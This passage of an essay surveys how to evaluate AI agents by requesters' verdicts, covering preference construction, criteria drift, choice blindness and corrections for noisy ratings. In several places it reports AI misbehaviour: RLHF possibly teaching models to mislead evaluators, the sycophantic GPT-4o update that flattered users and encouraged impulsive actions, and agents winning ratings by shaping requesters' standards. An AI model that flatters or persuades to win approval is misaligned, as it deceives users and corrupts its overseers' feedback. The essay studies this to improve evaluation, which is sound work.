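These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious bugs. The training process cut off part of the input, so the model often couldn't learn to be correct and had little to gain except by being persuasive. This affected about 35% of the programming prompts. When they repeated the question-answering experiment that used the general reward model, with a newer model and the bugs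 fixed, the result reversed. Training greatly improved accuracy and did not appear to teach the model to mislead.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the other two experiments, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Their result suggests that the incentive matters most when a model can't easily earn approval by doing the work properly. An agent could be in that position if its task is very hard or it lacks the information it needs, even if the training code has no bugs.

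In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The people pressing these buttons were mostly judging answers to their own questions, so their ratings were requesters' verdicts at delivery.

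OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the problem, since it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

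The new model did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users and released the model. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the trial.

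OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Wider use and closer attention were enough to reveal the problem, so OpenAI didn't have to wait months for harm to show up in people's lives. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch advice that people come to regret, but it may miss flattery they go on enjoying, or an agent that has changed what they want.

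### When the end-state check is wrong

Liang, Bodhwani, Li and their colleagues all measure success with a fixed check. A defender of the requester's verdict at delivery could reply that when work satisfies the requester but fails the check, the check may be at fault. It covers only what its author thought to include, and the requester may have valued something else.

The reply is plainly right about some of Li and colleagues' results. In 11.2% of the runs that lost points, the agent stopped because the requester had asked it to. In another case, the original task named three businesses, but the simulated requester asked only for a gym nearby. The agent found one that suited the requester, but the run failed every criterion. Checks can also be too generous. A young traveller's task included sending a listing to a group chat. The agent never sent it but still passed, because the check covered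 only the search settings.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee a happy requester either. The simulated requesters gave the top rating to only 62.7% of the 646 runs that met every requirement of the original task, and they rated 25.9% at 3 or below. Liang and colleagues' measure of true utility is also rather strict, since someone who planned to buy an 8K television but bought a 4K one and was delighted with it would score −1.

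But the reply doesn't help with the T-shirts. The panel thought well of that conversation because it believed a false statement, and a customer who knew the truth would want the other order changed. A satisfied requester's verdict should count against the check only if the requester would still give it after seeing what the agent did. An evaluator can find out by showing Ruth the actual reservation and asking her again. Li and colleagues' second rating nearly does this, but their simulated requester could see the original instruction and often judged by it. A real requester who had asked for a draft would presumably be pleased that the agent hadn't sent anything.

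Bodhwani and colleagues treat satisfaction and task completion as separate qualities and recommend that developers check both. This makes sense for customer service, where people care about courtesy as well as getting the right shirt. But developers still have to decide what to do with an agent that is better on one and worse on the other.

### How long to wait

Verification takes minutes, but some consequences take months. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much an evaluator can miss by stopping early. Let γ be the discount applied at each step, a number between 0 and 1, and let r_max and r_min be the most and least value that one step can bring. If the evaluator compares two systems after N steps, the error in the estimated difference between them is at most

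γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Suppose each step is a week, γ is 0.9, and a week can be worth anything from 0 to 1. The limit is then 3.1 after 10 weeks, 1.1 after 20 and 0.13 after 40, out of a possible total of 10. By this measure, a longer wait is always better.

The proof assumes, however, that the evaluator sees only the consequences of the work, and other events can also affect Ruth's verdict. If her team's plan has failed by March because a competitor cut its prices, she may think badly of the lodge where they wrote it. Knowing how everything turned out also exposes her to hindsight bias. The thing being judged can change too, as when *EverydayBench* scores fell because web pages had changed.

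These later events make agents harder to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two agents' average ratings, an evaluator needs roughly 16(σ/d)² requesters for each agent, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If d is 0.5 and σ is 1 at delivery, 64 requesters for each agent are enough. If unrelated events double σ by the spring, the evaluator needs 256. If the effect of the booking has also halved, the evaluator needs 1,024. A randomized comparison of many requesters can average out unrelated events, but Ruth can't use it to find out which of them spoiled her own plan.

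Waiting also makes a verdict less useful to the person who gives it. If Ruth rejects the lodge at delivery, she may still have time to cancel, but a week after the trip she can only complain. The developer has a similar problem, because a verdict that arrives after six months may concern a model the company has already replaced. Simulated consequences avoid the delay and spare people the harm of living through bad advice, which is why Liang and colleagues use them. They are most convincing when the outcome is easy to predict, but in those cases a quick check of the finished work would often be enough.

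A reasonable waiting time before judging the work depends on the task. A customer can judge a change to a T-shirt order when the parcel arrives. Someone who asks an agent to choose a pension fund might need thirty years to find out whether it chose well, and by then the markets will have affected the result far more than the agent did.

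## What if the preference forms only when the result is seen?

Checking the work and waiting for its consequences both help a requester apply a standard she already has. They can't do that for a constructed preference. If Ruth would have accepted "anywhere nice" until she saw the lodge's photographs, her wish for a town formed only then, so she had no earlier standard to apply.

### Preferences built on the spot

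In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews more than two decades of experiments on preferences and argues that people often build their preferences while answering the question, rather than looking them up on a mental "master list". This is most likely when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals. Theories of rational choice assume that two equivalent ways of asking for a preference will produce the same ranking. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents each. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other, a long shot, gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average:

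11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9.

Gamblers first chose which of two bets they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

The usual explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts down too little, whereas someone choosing focuses more on the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, redesigned the experiment to deal with them, and still got reversals. Later experimenters eliminated reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which Ruth has when she books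 her one offsite a year.

The gamblers presumably all wanted to win money, but they seem to have had no fixed idea of how much prize money they would give up for better odds. Ruth may likewise want both quiet and an easy journey without having decided how much of one she would give up for the other. An evaluator who asks her to choose between a lodge and a hotel might then get a different ranking from one who asks her to rate each out of ten.

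In their 2006 book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic write that people build preferences from "whatever cues are available", including misleading ones. When an agent delivers finished work, the most available cue is the work itself.

### "I'll know it when I see it"

Software developers have long had clients who can't say what they want until they see something, and so can't supply complete requirements at the start. Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, recalls a time when requirements came before design, cost estimates and programming, and had to be complete, consistent, traceable and testable. Boehm lists IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it", among the developments that made requirements harder to deal with.

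AI has made it much easier to show people a result. *Vibe coding* (2025) examines videos of people who program by telling an AI system what they want. In every video, the creator's ideas grew beyond the original vision, sometimes because the first output disappointed them and sometimes because new ideas came to them as they looked at it. One creator got code that did not match her intention but gave her ideas for later versions. People who film themselves programming may be more inclined to explore than someone who just wants a job done, so we can't infer from these videos how common such changes are.

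A person who says "I'll know it when I see it" may have a standard that they can't put into words, or may have no standard yet, and it is hard to tell which. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that displays possible changes of style as controls, on the theory that a writer may not think to ask for a less deferential message but will recognise the wish once they see a control for it. The writer would move the slider whether they had disliked deference all along or got the idea from the control.

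Models of requesters tend to cover only people who already have a preference, even if they haven't stated or recognized it. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives its users latent intentions that become concrete when an assistant mentions a relevant option. It acknowledges that this is discovery rather than construction, since the assistant can only bring out what users were already disposed to want. It also assumes that users never go back on an intention once they discover it. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), a user adds requirements as the work proceeds, but the final requirements and acceptance checks are the same as when the user states everything at the start. An agent could do well on either without being tested with a requester whose preference has not yet formed.

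### Criteria drift

People who grade AI outputs also find that their standards change as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who had built software on language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had processed 100 tweets, with instructions to extract and describe up to three well-known entities from each, excluding hashtags. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to assemble automatic checks for these outputs. Their tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria, had them grade individual outputs thumbs up or thumbs down, and picked the checks that best matched those grades.

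Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a rule that the extracted entities must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. Another practitioner noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and was no longer sure what the ban on hashtags should cover, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

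Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade, but they also need to grade to work out their criteria, so they can't settle the criteria completely beforehand. Shankar and colleagues doubt that an extra hour or two would have solved the problem, because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to a particular model's behaviour, and a new model or prompt could start the process again. Their paper compares this to a court of law, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving.

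A 40-minute study of nine people can't establish that fixing the criteria in advance is impossible, though it is plausible that nobody can foresee every way a piece of work might go wrong. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the time short. The practitioners they studied were also not requesters. The researchers supplied the task, and most of the practitioners probably had no use for a list of names from tweets, so it isn't surprising that they had few firm views about it. A marketing manager who wanted to count mentions of Nike would have known whether to count the hashtag.

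Criteria drift also covers several different changes. The practitioner who wondered about "#Nike" may have been deciding something for the first time. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or may have resigned themselves to what GPT-3.5-Turbo could do. If a better model had followed the rule every time, they might never have relaxed it. One practitioner twice gave a thumbs down to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades, so those verdicts depended more on the order of grading than on any standard.

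Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in *Who's Keeping Score?*, where they asked 12 practitioners to refine a language model's scores for records such as essays, patient notes and candidates' CVs. Nine struggled to arrive at a full set of criteria and worked them out gradually. Chopra and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of grasping everything in a large set of records, which is a lack of information about the cases and not necessarily a lack of preferences. This study shares several authors with the earlier one, so it is not fully independent support.

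The 15 practitioners studied in *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) made some of their criteria more specific and others more general. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people a variety of contexts so that they don't write criteria that suit only the few outputs in front of them.

### Reminding people of a standard, or giving them one

An output can remind a person of a standard they already hold, or it can anchor them, so they come to expect whatever they saw first. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to criteria drift in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI answers to three requests in the relevant field. Participants first spent about 10 minutes per request writing criteria from the request alone.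 They then read three answers from different models and spent about 15 minutes adding to or revising their criteria.

Some of the later criteria look like old standards that people remembered when they saw a mistake. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a rule against both. She had very likely disapproved of them for years. Other criteria look more like descriptions of the answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw the answers, but they wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. One wanted a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations. Experts and lay users also asked for more similar things after seeing the answers, often because both groups picked out features that the answers already had.

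Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change in experts' criteria after they see outputs is real drift and how much is a response to those particular outputs. They compare the second case to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output. This protects the criteria from anchoring but leaves out anything an expert would remember only on seeing a mistake, so they also want experts to take a second look if the budget allows.

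The experiment can't show whether the answers reminded people of what they already valued or gave them new ideas, because everyone in a field read the same three answers. The criteria would have converged in either case. The experiment also had no group that tried a second time without seeing any answers, so some of the new criteria may have come simply from another 15 minutes' thought.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) study the human feedback used to train language models. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other things a rating can record: a preference constructed on the spot, an answer from someone with no preference, and an error caused by how the question was asked. They propose checking whether people give the same answer at a later date, when the wording changes, and when the options appear in a different order. In tests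 on existing datasets, excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Inconsistent raters can therefore greatly affect a label. But the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose would miss an anchor whose effect lasts. If the photographs left Ruth with a permanent preference for towns, she would give the same answer next week, however the question was worded, and the preference would look like one she had always had.

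Asking for reasons is not a reliable way to find out either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page that asked for the explanation secretly showed the rejected response in place of the chosen one. People failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus, was then shown one that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate. Ruth would surely notice if someone replaced her lodge with a hotel, because she cares about the offsite, whereas Wu's participants were reading unfamiliar text for pay. Even so, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a preference existed before the question.

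Direct evidence on anchoring by AI outputs is mixed. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people edited an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. They made far fewer and smaller changes than the researchers expected. The paragraphs may have already reflected their opinions accurately, or people may have settled for what was on the page. *Inkspire* (2025) reviews experiments on whether generative AI makes designers more likely to get stuck on one idea and finds that their results conflict.

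### Which of Ruth's preferences should count?

If Ruth began to want a town only when she saw the lodge, an evaluator has to decide whether that wish counts against the booking. The evaluator could go by her original preference, the one she holds on seeing the lodge, or the one she holds after comparing it with some alternatives.

The lodge satisfies Ruth's original preference, since she only wanted somewhere nice. That preference is the fairest standard for judging the agent's choice, because no question at t0 would have uncovered a wish for a town, and the agent can't influence a preference that was fixed before it started. But it doesn't help decide what to do now, because Ruth's earlier lack of an opinion about hills is not a reason to send eight people there.

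What people say in advance may also fail to predict what they will choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted AI help with an email. But in 750 choices between pairs of emails, urgency did not predict what they chose, and the effort of writing the email was the best predictor. They were wrong mainly about urgency, since they had ranked effort almost as high (an average rank of 2.18, against 2.06 for urgency). If Ruth had written at t0 that scenery mattered most to her, she could have been just as mistaken.

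The lodge fails if it is judged by the preference Ruth has when she sees it. She now knows more about the lodge than she did when she wrote the request, and she is the one who has to go there. But she has seen only one venue. If the agent had booked a hotel by the station instead, she might have disliked the traffic and the patterned carpet and wished for pine trees. She would then reject whichever venue she saw, and an evaluator could not use her verdicts to tell which agent had done better.

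The evaluator could find out what Ruth wants after comparing by showing her the lodge, the station hotel and a farmhouse near a railway line, with the same facts about each. If she still wants to be in town, the case against the lodge is much stronger. If she goes back to the lodge, her first reaction was probably to the photographs. Slovic quotes advice that suits this approach, from researchers who put a value on environmental improvements. They thought that someone asking about unfamiliar matters should act less like an archaeologist uncovering a value and more like an architect helping to build a defensible one.

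A comparison still isn't neutral. Somebody has to pick the alternatives, and adding a luxurious venue far beyond Ruth's budget would make the other three look shabby. Choosing also changes how people weigh things. In an experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives. Slovic and others suggest that people who are choosing look for a reason that is easy to justify. Ruth might choose the hotel because everyone can get home at night, which is easy to justify, but enjoy the lodge more.

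Ruth's preference may shift again once she picks a venue. According to research that *Constructive Alignment* reviews, people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their first preference was weak or uncertain. The evaluator should therefore record which venues Ruth finds acceptable before asking her to pick one. This also avoids failing an acceptable lodge just because she preferred another.

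Ruth's original preference is the right one for grading the agent's choice of venue, although an evaluator could still mark the agent down for paying before she had seen any pictures. The preference she holds after comparing options is the best guide for deciding whether to keep the booking. The preference she forms on seeing a single result is the easiest to collect, but it is the weakest label of the three because it depends so much on which result she happened to see.

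### When the output shapes the standard

Judging work by a preference that the work helped to form is circular, as Carroll and colleagues' notation shows. If x is the venue that Ruth sees and θ(x) is her state of mind after seeing it, her rating is R_θ(x)(x). Here x appears twice because the venue affects the rating both through its own qualities and through the standard Ruth applies to it.

Suppose the lodge scores 9 out of 10 for quiet and 3 for ease of travel, while the hotel scores 4 and 8. If Ruth sees the lodge first and likes the idea of a retreat, she might give quiet a weight of 0.8 and travel 0.2. If she sees the hotel first and likes the idea of walking to dinner, she might give quiet 0.2 and travel 0.8.

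| Venue | Rating if she saw the lodge first | Rating if she saw the hotel first |
|---|---|---|
| Lodge | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8 | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 |
| Hotel | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2 |

An agent that books the lodge gets 7.8, and an agent that books the hotel gets 7.2. Each agent's choice helped set the standard by which it was rated, so the difference of 0.6 doesn't show that the lodge is better. Training on such ratings would reward an agent for finding better venues, but also for making requesters care about whatever its venue offers. A line in the confirmation about "escaping the distractions of town" might be enough to make them care. *DiscoverLLM* notes that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction of their own, so the problem should be worst for the vaguest requests.

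Judging is most circular when a language model writes the criteria after reading the output. Szymanski and colleagues also had five language models write criteria before and after reading the answers. Afterward, the models mostly turned what they had read into requirements. One answer to an algebra problem multiplied both sides by 4, and a model then wrote a criterion crediting the response for identifying that step. An answer can hardly fail criteria taken from it, and Szymanski and colleagues warn that writing criteria this way could make errors and omissions look legitimate.

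But learning from the work is not a fault in itself. If Ruth reads on the lodge's website that there is only one road in, and this makes her think about how people would get home, she has learned something relevant and should be able to use it. The information would matter just as much if she had read about the hotel first.

### Showing people different first outputs

Evaluators can use this to tell whether seeing a venue informed people's criteria or anchored them. They could recruit managers who all need a similar offsite, show half of them the lodge first and the other half the hotel first, and ask everyone to write down their criteria. They would then show everyone both venues, with the same facts, and ask them to revise their criteria.

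Suppose that after seeing one venue, 60% of the lodge group and 30% of the hotel group require somewhere to eat within walking distance. If the gap isn't chance, the venue caused it, but perhaps by giving the lodge group useful information. Once everyone has seen both venues, the two groups have the same information, so a gap that came from information alone should close. If it doesn't, the order in which people saw the venues is affecting their standards. An evaluator would need about 44 managers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point gap, and about 400 per group for a 10-point gap.

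*First Impressions* (2026) uses a similar design for online shopping. Participants see an AI summary of a product, either positive or negative, and user reviews. Some always see the summary first and others always see the reviews first, so the researchers can measure whether what participants see first anchors their final judgment.

The evaluators could also apply each group's revised criteria to both venues. The figures might look like this:

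| Criteria written by | Share that pass the lodge | Share that pass the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who saw the lodge first | 80% | 50% |
| Managers who saw the hotel first | 55% | 75% |

On average, the venue managers saw first meets 77.5% of their criteria and the other meets 52.5%, a 25-point advantage for the first. An advantage near zero would suggest that order makes little difference overall. A negative one would mean that people tend to turn against whatever they see first, as Ruth did with the lodge, which would also be a problem for anyone using their verdicts as ground truth.

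A third group should write criteria, wait, then revise them without seeing any venue. If these managers add as many new criteria as the other groups, the additions probably come from having more time to think. Asking all three groups again a few weeks later would identify preferences that fade, but not those an early anchor has made permanent.

These tests measure how strongly first outputs affect a group of requesters. They can't show whether Ruth herself would have wanted a town if the agent had shown her the hotel first, because she has already seen the lodge.

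## What if the requester did not know what they needed, or judges it wrongly?

Ruth may also have had a need that she couldn't state, or she may fail to recognise work that meets it. Unlike a constructed preference, such a need exists before her verdict and gives the evaluator a standard for judging that verdict, so she can be wrong.

Suppose the lodge's meeting room has fixed rows of seats, like a lecture hall. Ruth's team always plans around a big table and would get nothing done there. But nobody at the office has ever had to ask for a table, so she doesn't think of it as a requirement. It is a tacit requirement, one that a person doesn't realise they have or can't put into words. Ruth might also accept a contract that lets the lodge cancel at a week's notice and keep the deposit, because she isn't a lawyer and doesn't understand the clause. Or she might reject a good booking because she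 misread the date.

Ruth will notice the seats as soon as she walks into the room, and she will probably catch the misread date if she looks again. But she could read the contract ten times without seeing the problem, and if the lodge doesn't cancel, she won't discover it on the trip either.

### Needs that nobody writes down

*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes tacit knowledge as "unknown knowns" and says developers mainly use interviews to bring it out. Ruth's knowledge about the two people with babies was different, because she would have mentioned them if asked. To learn about the table, an agent would need to ask a more specific question, such as how the team likes to work.

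People can misjudge what they need even when they write the specification for themselves. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a grading system whose developer was also its user and its subject expert. The acceptance criteria for one feature called for a checkbox for each grading criterion. The feature met its specification, but using it revealed that the developer needed readable feedback instead. Better communication couldn't have prevented this, because the requester and the developer were the same person. This is one incident from one project, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

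*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* argues that language models are likely to be poor at tasks involving tacit knowledge, because people seldom write it down and so it rarely appears in training data. That is probably too pessimistic about needs that many people share. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents on requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of someone who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment but may still need emergency contacts to get through. Somebody has surely written about that need, even if this user never thought of it. A model has much less information about the habits of Ruth's team.

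### Clients who can't check the work

Clients of specialists often have to judge work they can't check. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studies academic advising and predicts similar dynamics in finance, law, medical triage and technical support, where people judge experts by the performance they observe. Judging by observed performance works badly when a fault rarely shows. If the lodge cancels on one group in a hundred, 99 of every 100 requesters who signed the bad contract will have no complaint.

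A lay requester can judge work better with the right information. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) finds that people familiar with a problem could confidently check an AI's answer without any explanation. People who had no idea how to solve it did better with an explanation than with the answer alone. They were also less likely to accept wrong answers when they saw points for and against them than when they saw a summary of the model's reasoning. For Ruth, one sentence saying that the lodge can cancel and keep her money might be enough, but someone who understands the clause has to write it.

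### Searchers who rejected what they were looking for

The best evidence that requesters make plain errors comes from *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023). The seven researchers wrote 50 searches about things they wanted to know, such as the price of a PlayStation 5 or whether lilies are poisonous to cats. For each search, the researcher who wrote it graded about 207 web pages as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. Two outsiders, a student and a professional labeller, graded the same pages as "bronze" judges, with the researcher's one-sentence description of what the search was for.

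In the 25 searches where owners and outsiders saw the pages in the same order, Sakai and colleagues selected 218 pages that the owner had rejected but both outsiders had accepted, with at least one outsider rating the page highly relevant. When the owners looked at these pages again, they judged 68 relevant and 34 highly relevant, reversing 46.8% of their rejections. Many of their notes on the highly relevant pages amounted to "I don't know why I missed this". Other cases were borderline, such as a page that mentioned a console's price but was mainly about something else.

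The second time, the owners had an average of 9.5 pages per search to judge instead of 207, and they knew that the outsiders had accepted every one. Sakai and colleagues think this made the owners more attentive and curious. It may also have made them more deferential to the outsiders. The researchers could have tested for deference by mixing in some pages that everyone had rejected, without telling the owners which were which, but the owners were the researchers and knew the purpose of the exercise.

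The 46.8% also covers only the rejections that were rechecked, so it is not the owners' error rate. They had rejected 3,537 pages in those 25 searches, and the 102 reversals are just under 3% of that total. The true share of mistakes could be higher, because nobody rechecked the other 3,319 rejections, or lower if some of the reversals were themselves mistakes. The owners also did not recheck the pages they had accepted. The reversal rate varied a great deal between owners. One changed 2 of 15 verdicts and another changed 27 of 34.

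The study also compares the two groups of outsiders, each with five people. The table shows how long judges took and two measures of agreement between rankings of 18 search systems. Both measures use Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Judges | Average time per page | Agreement with the owners' ranking | Agreement between rankings from two halves of the searches |
|---|---|---|---|
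| Owners | 25.7 seconds | – | 0.37 |
| Professional labellers | 40.7 seconds | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Students | 20.8 seconds | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Rankings based on the professionals' labels put about 90% of pairs of systems in the same order as the owners' rankings did, compared with about 72% for the students' labels. The professionals' labels also produced more stable rankings than the owners' labels. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the quality of the stand-in judges probably mattered more than whether the judge owned the query.

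I find this plausible, but the evidence is limited. Sakai and colleagues inferred from the professionals' jobs and the time they took that they were more motivated or experienced, and had only one group of each kind. A stable ranking also isn't necessarily correct, since a judge who consistently misunderstands what people want can produce very stable rankings.

### Choosing one thing and defending another

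People can also lose track of what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

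People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when everything they reported afterwards was counted. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. People explained choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some of their reasons could apply only to the face they had rejected, but others could apply only to the face they had originally chosen, so the original choice still influenced some explanations.

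The effect also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched samples of jam and tea after shoppers had chosen one, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

This evidence shows that people often don't notice when they get something other than what they chose, at least when little depends on it. It doesn't show that their original choices were wrong. If Ruth picked a farmhouse from a list and the agent booked a similar one, she might thank the agent and explain why she had liked the booked one best. An evaluator should therefore record her choice when she makes it, and not rely on her to confirm it later.

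Wu's experiment with swapped AI responses was also a test of choice blindness. Wu then tested fifteen language models as possible replacements for human judges. When someone calmly but wrongly told the models they had chosen the other response, nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, probably because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. Thirteen of the models also faced a user who correctly stated their choice but said the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model switched to the other response 91.4% of the time. A simulated requester that behaved like this might drop a correct complaint as soon as the agent disputed it.

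### Asking the same person twice

A more direct way to test a verdict is to ask for it again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, with rates of 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

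People's judgments seem more consistent when the question doesn't depend on what they want. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and rated some pairs again after a long delay. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and never changed a rating by more than one point. Both studies have small samples, and their scales aren't directly comparable.

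Repeat consistency gives a rough idea of accuracy. Suppose that each verdict is right with probability q, and that mistakes on the two occasions are independent. The verdicts match if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of a match is

r = q² + (1 − q)².

If r is 0.68, q is 0.80. For the strong preferences, where r is 0.739, q is about 0.85. With only 75 comparisons, the overall q could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. People could also rate the two answers about the same the second time, which counts as a mismatch but isn't a reversal. The estimate of q will be too low if people really changed their minds, and too high if they made the same mistake both times.

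### Correcting for random mistakes

An evaluator who knows q can estimate how much of an agent's work is really acceptable. Let p be that share. Requesters accept good work with probability q and bad work with probability 1 − q, so the share they accept is

a = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

Solving this for p gives

p = (a − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

If requesters judge correctly 85% of the time (q = 0.85) and accept 60% of an agent's work, the agent's true success rate p is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. Random mistakes pull the acceptance rate towards 50%, so even an agent that never fails would have only 85% of its work accepted. They also shrink a true gap of 10 points between two agents to 7, because 2q − 1 is 0.7, so an evaluator needs roughly twice as many verdicts to detect it.

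The formula shows which kind of verdict is more likely to be mistaken, though it can't identify the individual mistakes. In this example, about 9% of acceptances and 24% of rejections are wrong, because there is more good work to reject by mistake than bad work to accept. An evaluator with time to check only some of the verdicts can expect to find more mistakes by starting with the rejections.

The formula assumes that requesters are equally likely to make a mistake about good work and about bad work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a general version from 1978 that drops this assumption. With s and f again standing for the shares of good and bad work that a judge accepts, p = (a − f)/(s − f). The same 60% acceptance rate can then mean quite different things:

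| Requesters' mistakes | Good work accepted (s) | Bad work accepted (f) | Share of work really acceptable (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely both ways | 85% | 15% | 64% |
| Mostly lenient | 95% | 25% | 50% |
| Mostly strict | 75% | 5% | 79% |

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) adjusts for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Its adjustment is the same formula with f = 0 and s = 0.68, the share of already merged patches that the maintainers accepted.

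The correction becomes very unstable when verdicts are little better than guesses. If q is 0.55, an error of 3 points in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 30 points in p. At q = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, and the verdicts contain no information about the work. Verdicts from a requester who approves everything are just as uninformative. Similarly, *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a fault rate of 0% from an automatic judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people check independently.

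As with outside raters, mistakes also need to be equally common for every agent being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with two small models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a language model judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. The judge was little better than chance on Gemma's answers and much more accurate on Qwen's, so no single correction could suit both.

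The value of q probably also varies between pieces of work. People in the ChatGPT study were least consistent when their preferences were slight, so mistakes are probably most common on close calls. Mistakes on close calls can also do more damage in training. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels used to train a reward model, the model learned almost nothing if the swapped labels were the closest calls, but still learned most of what it otherwise would have if they were the clearest.

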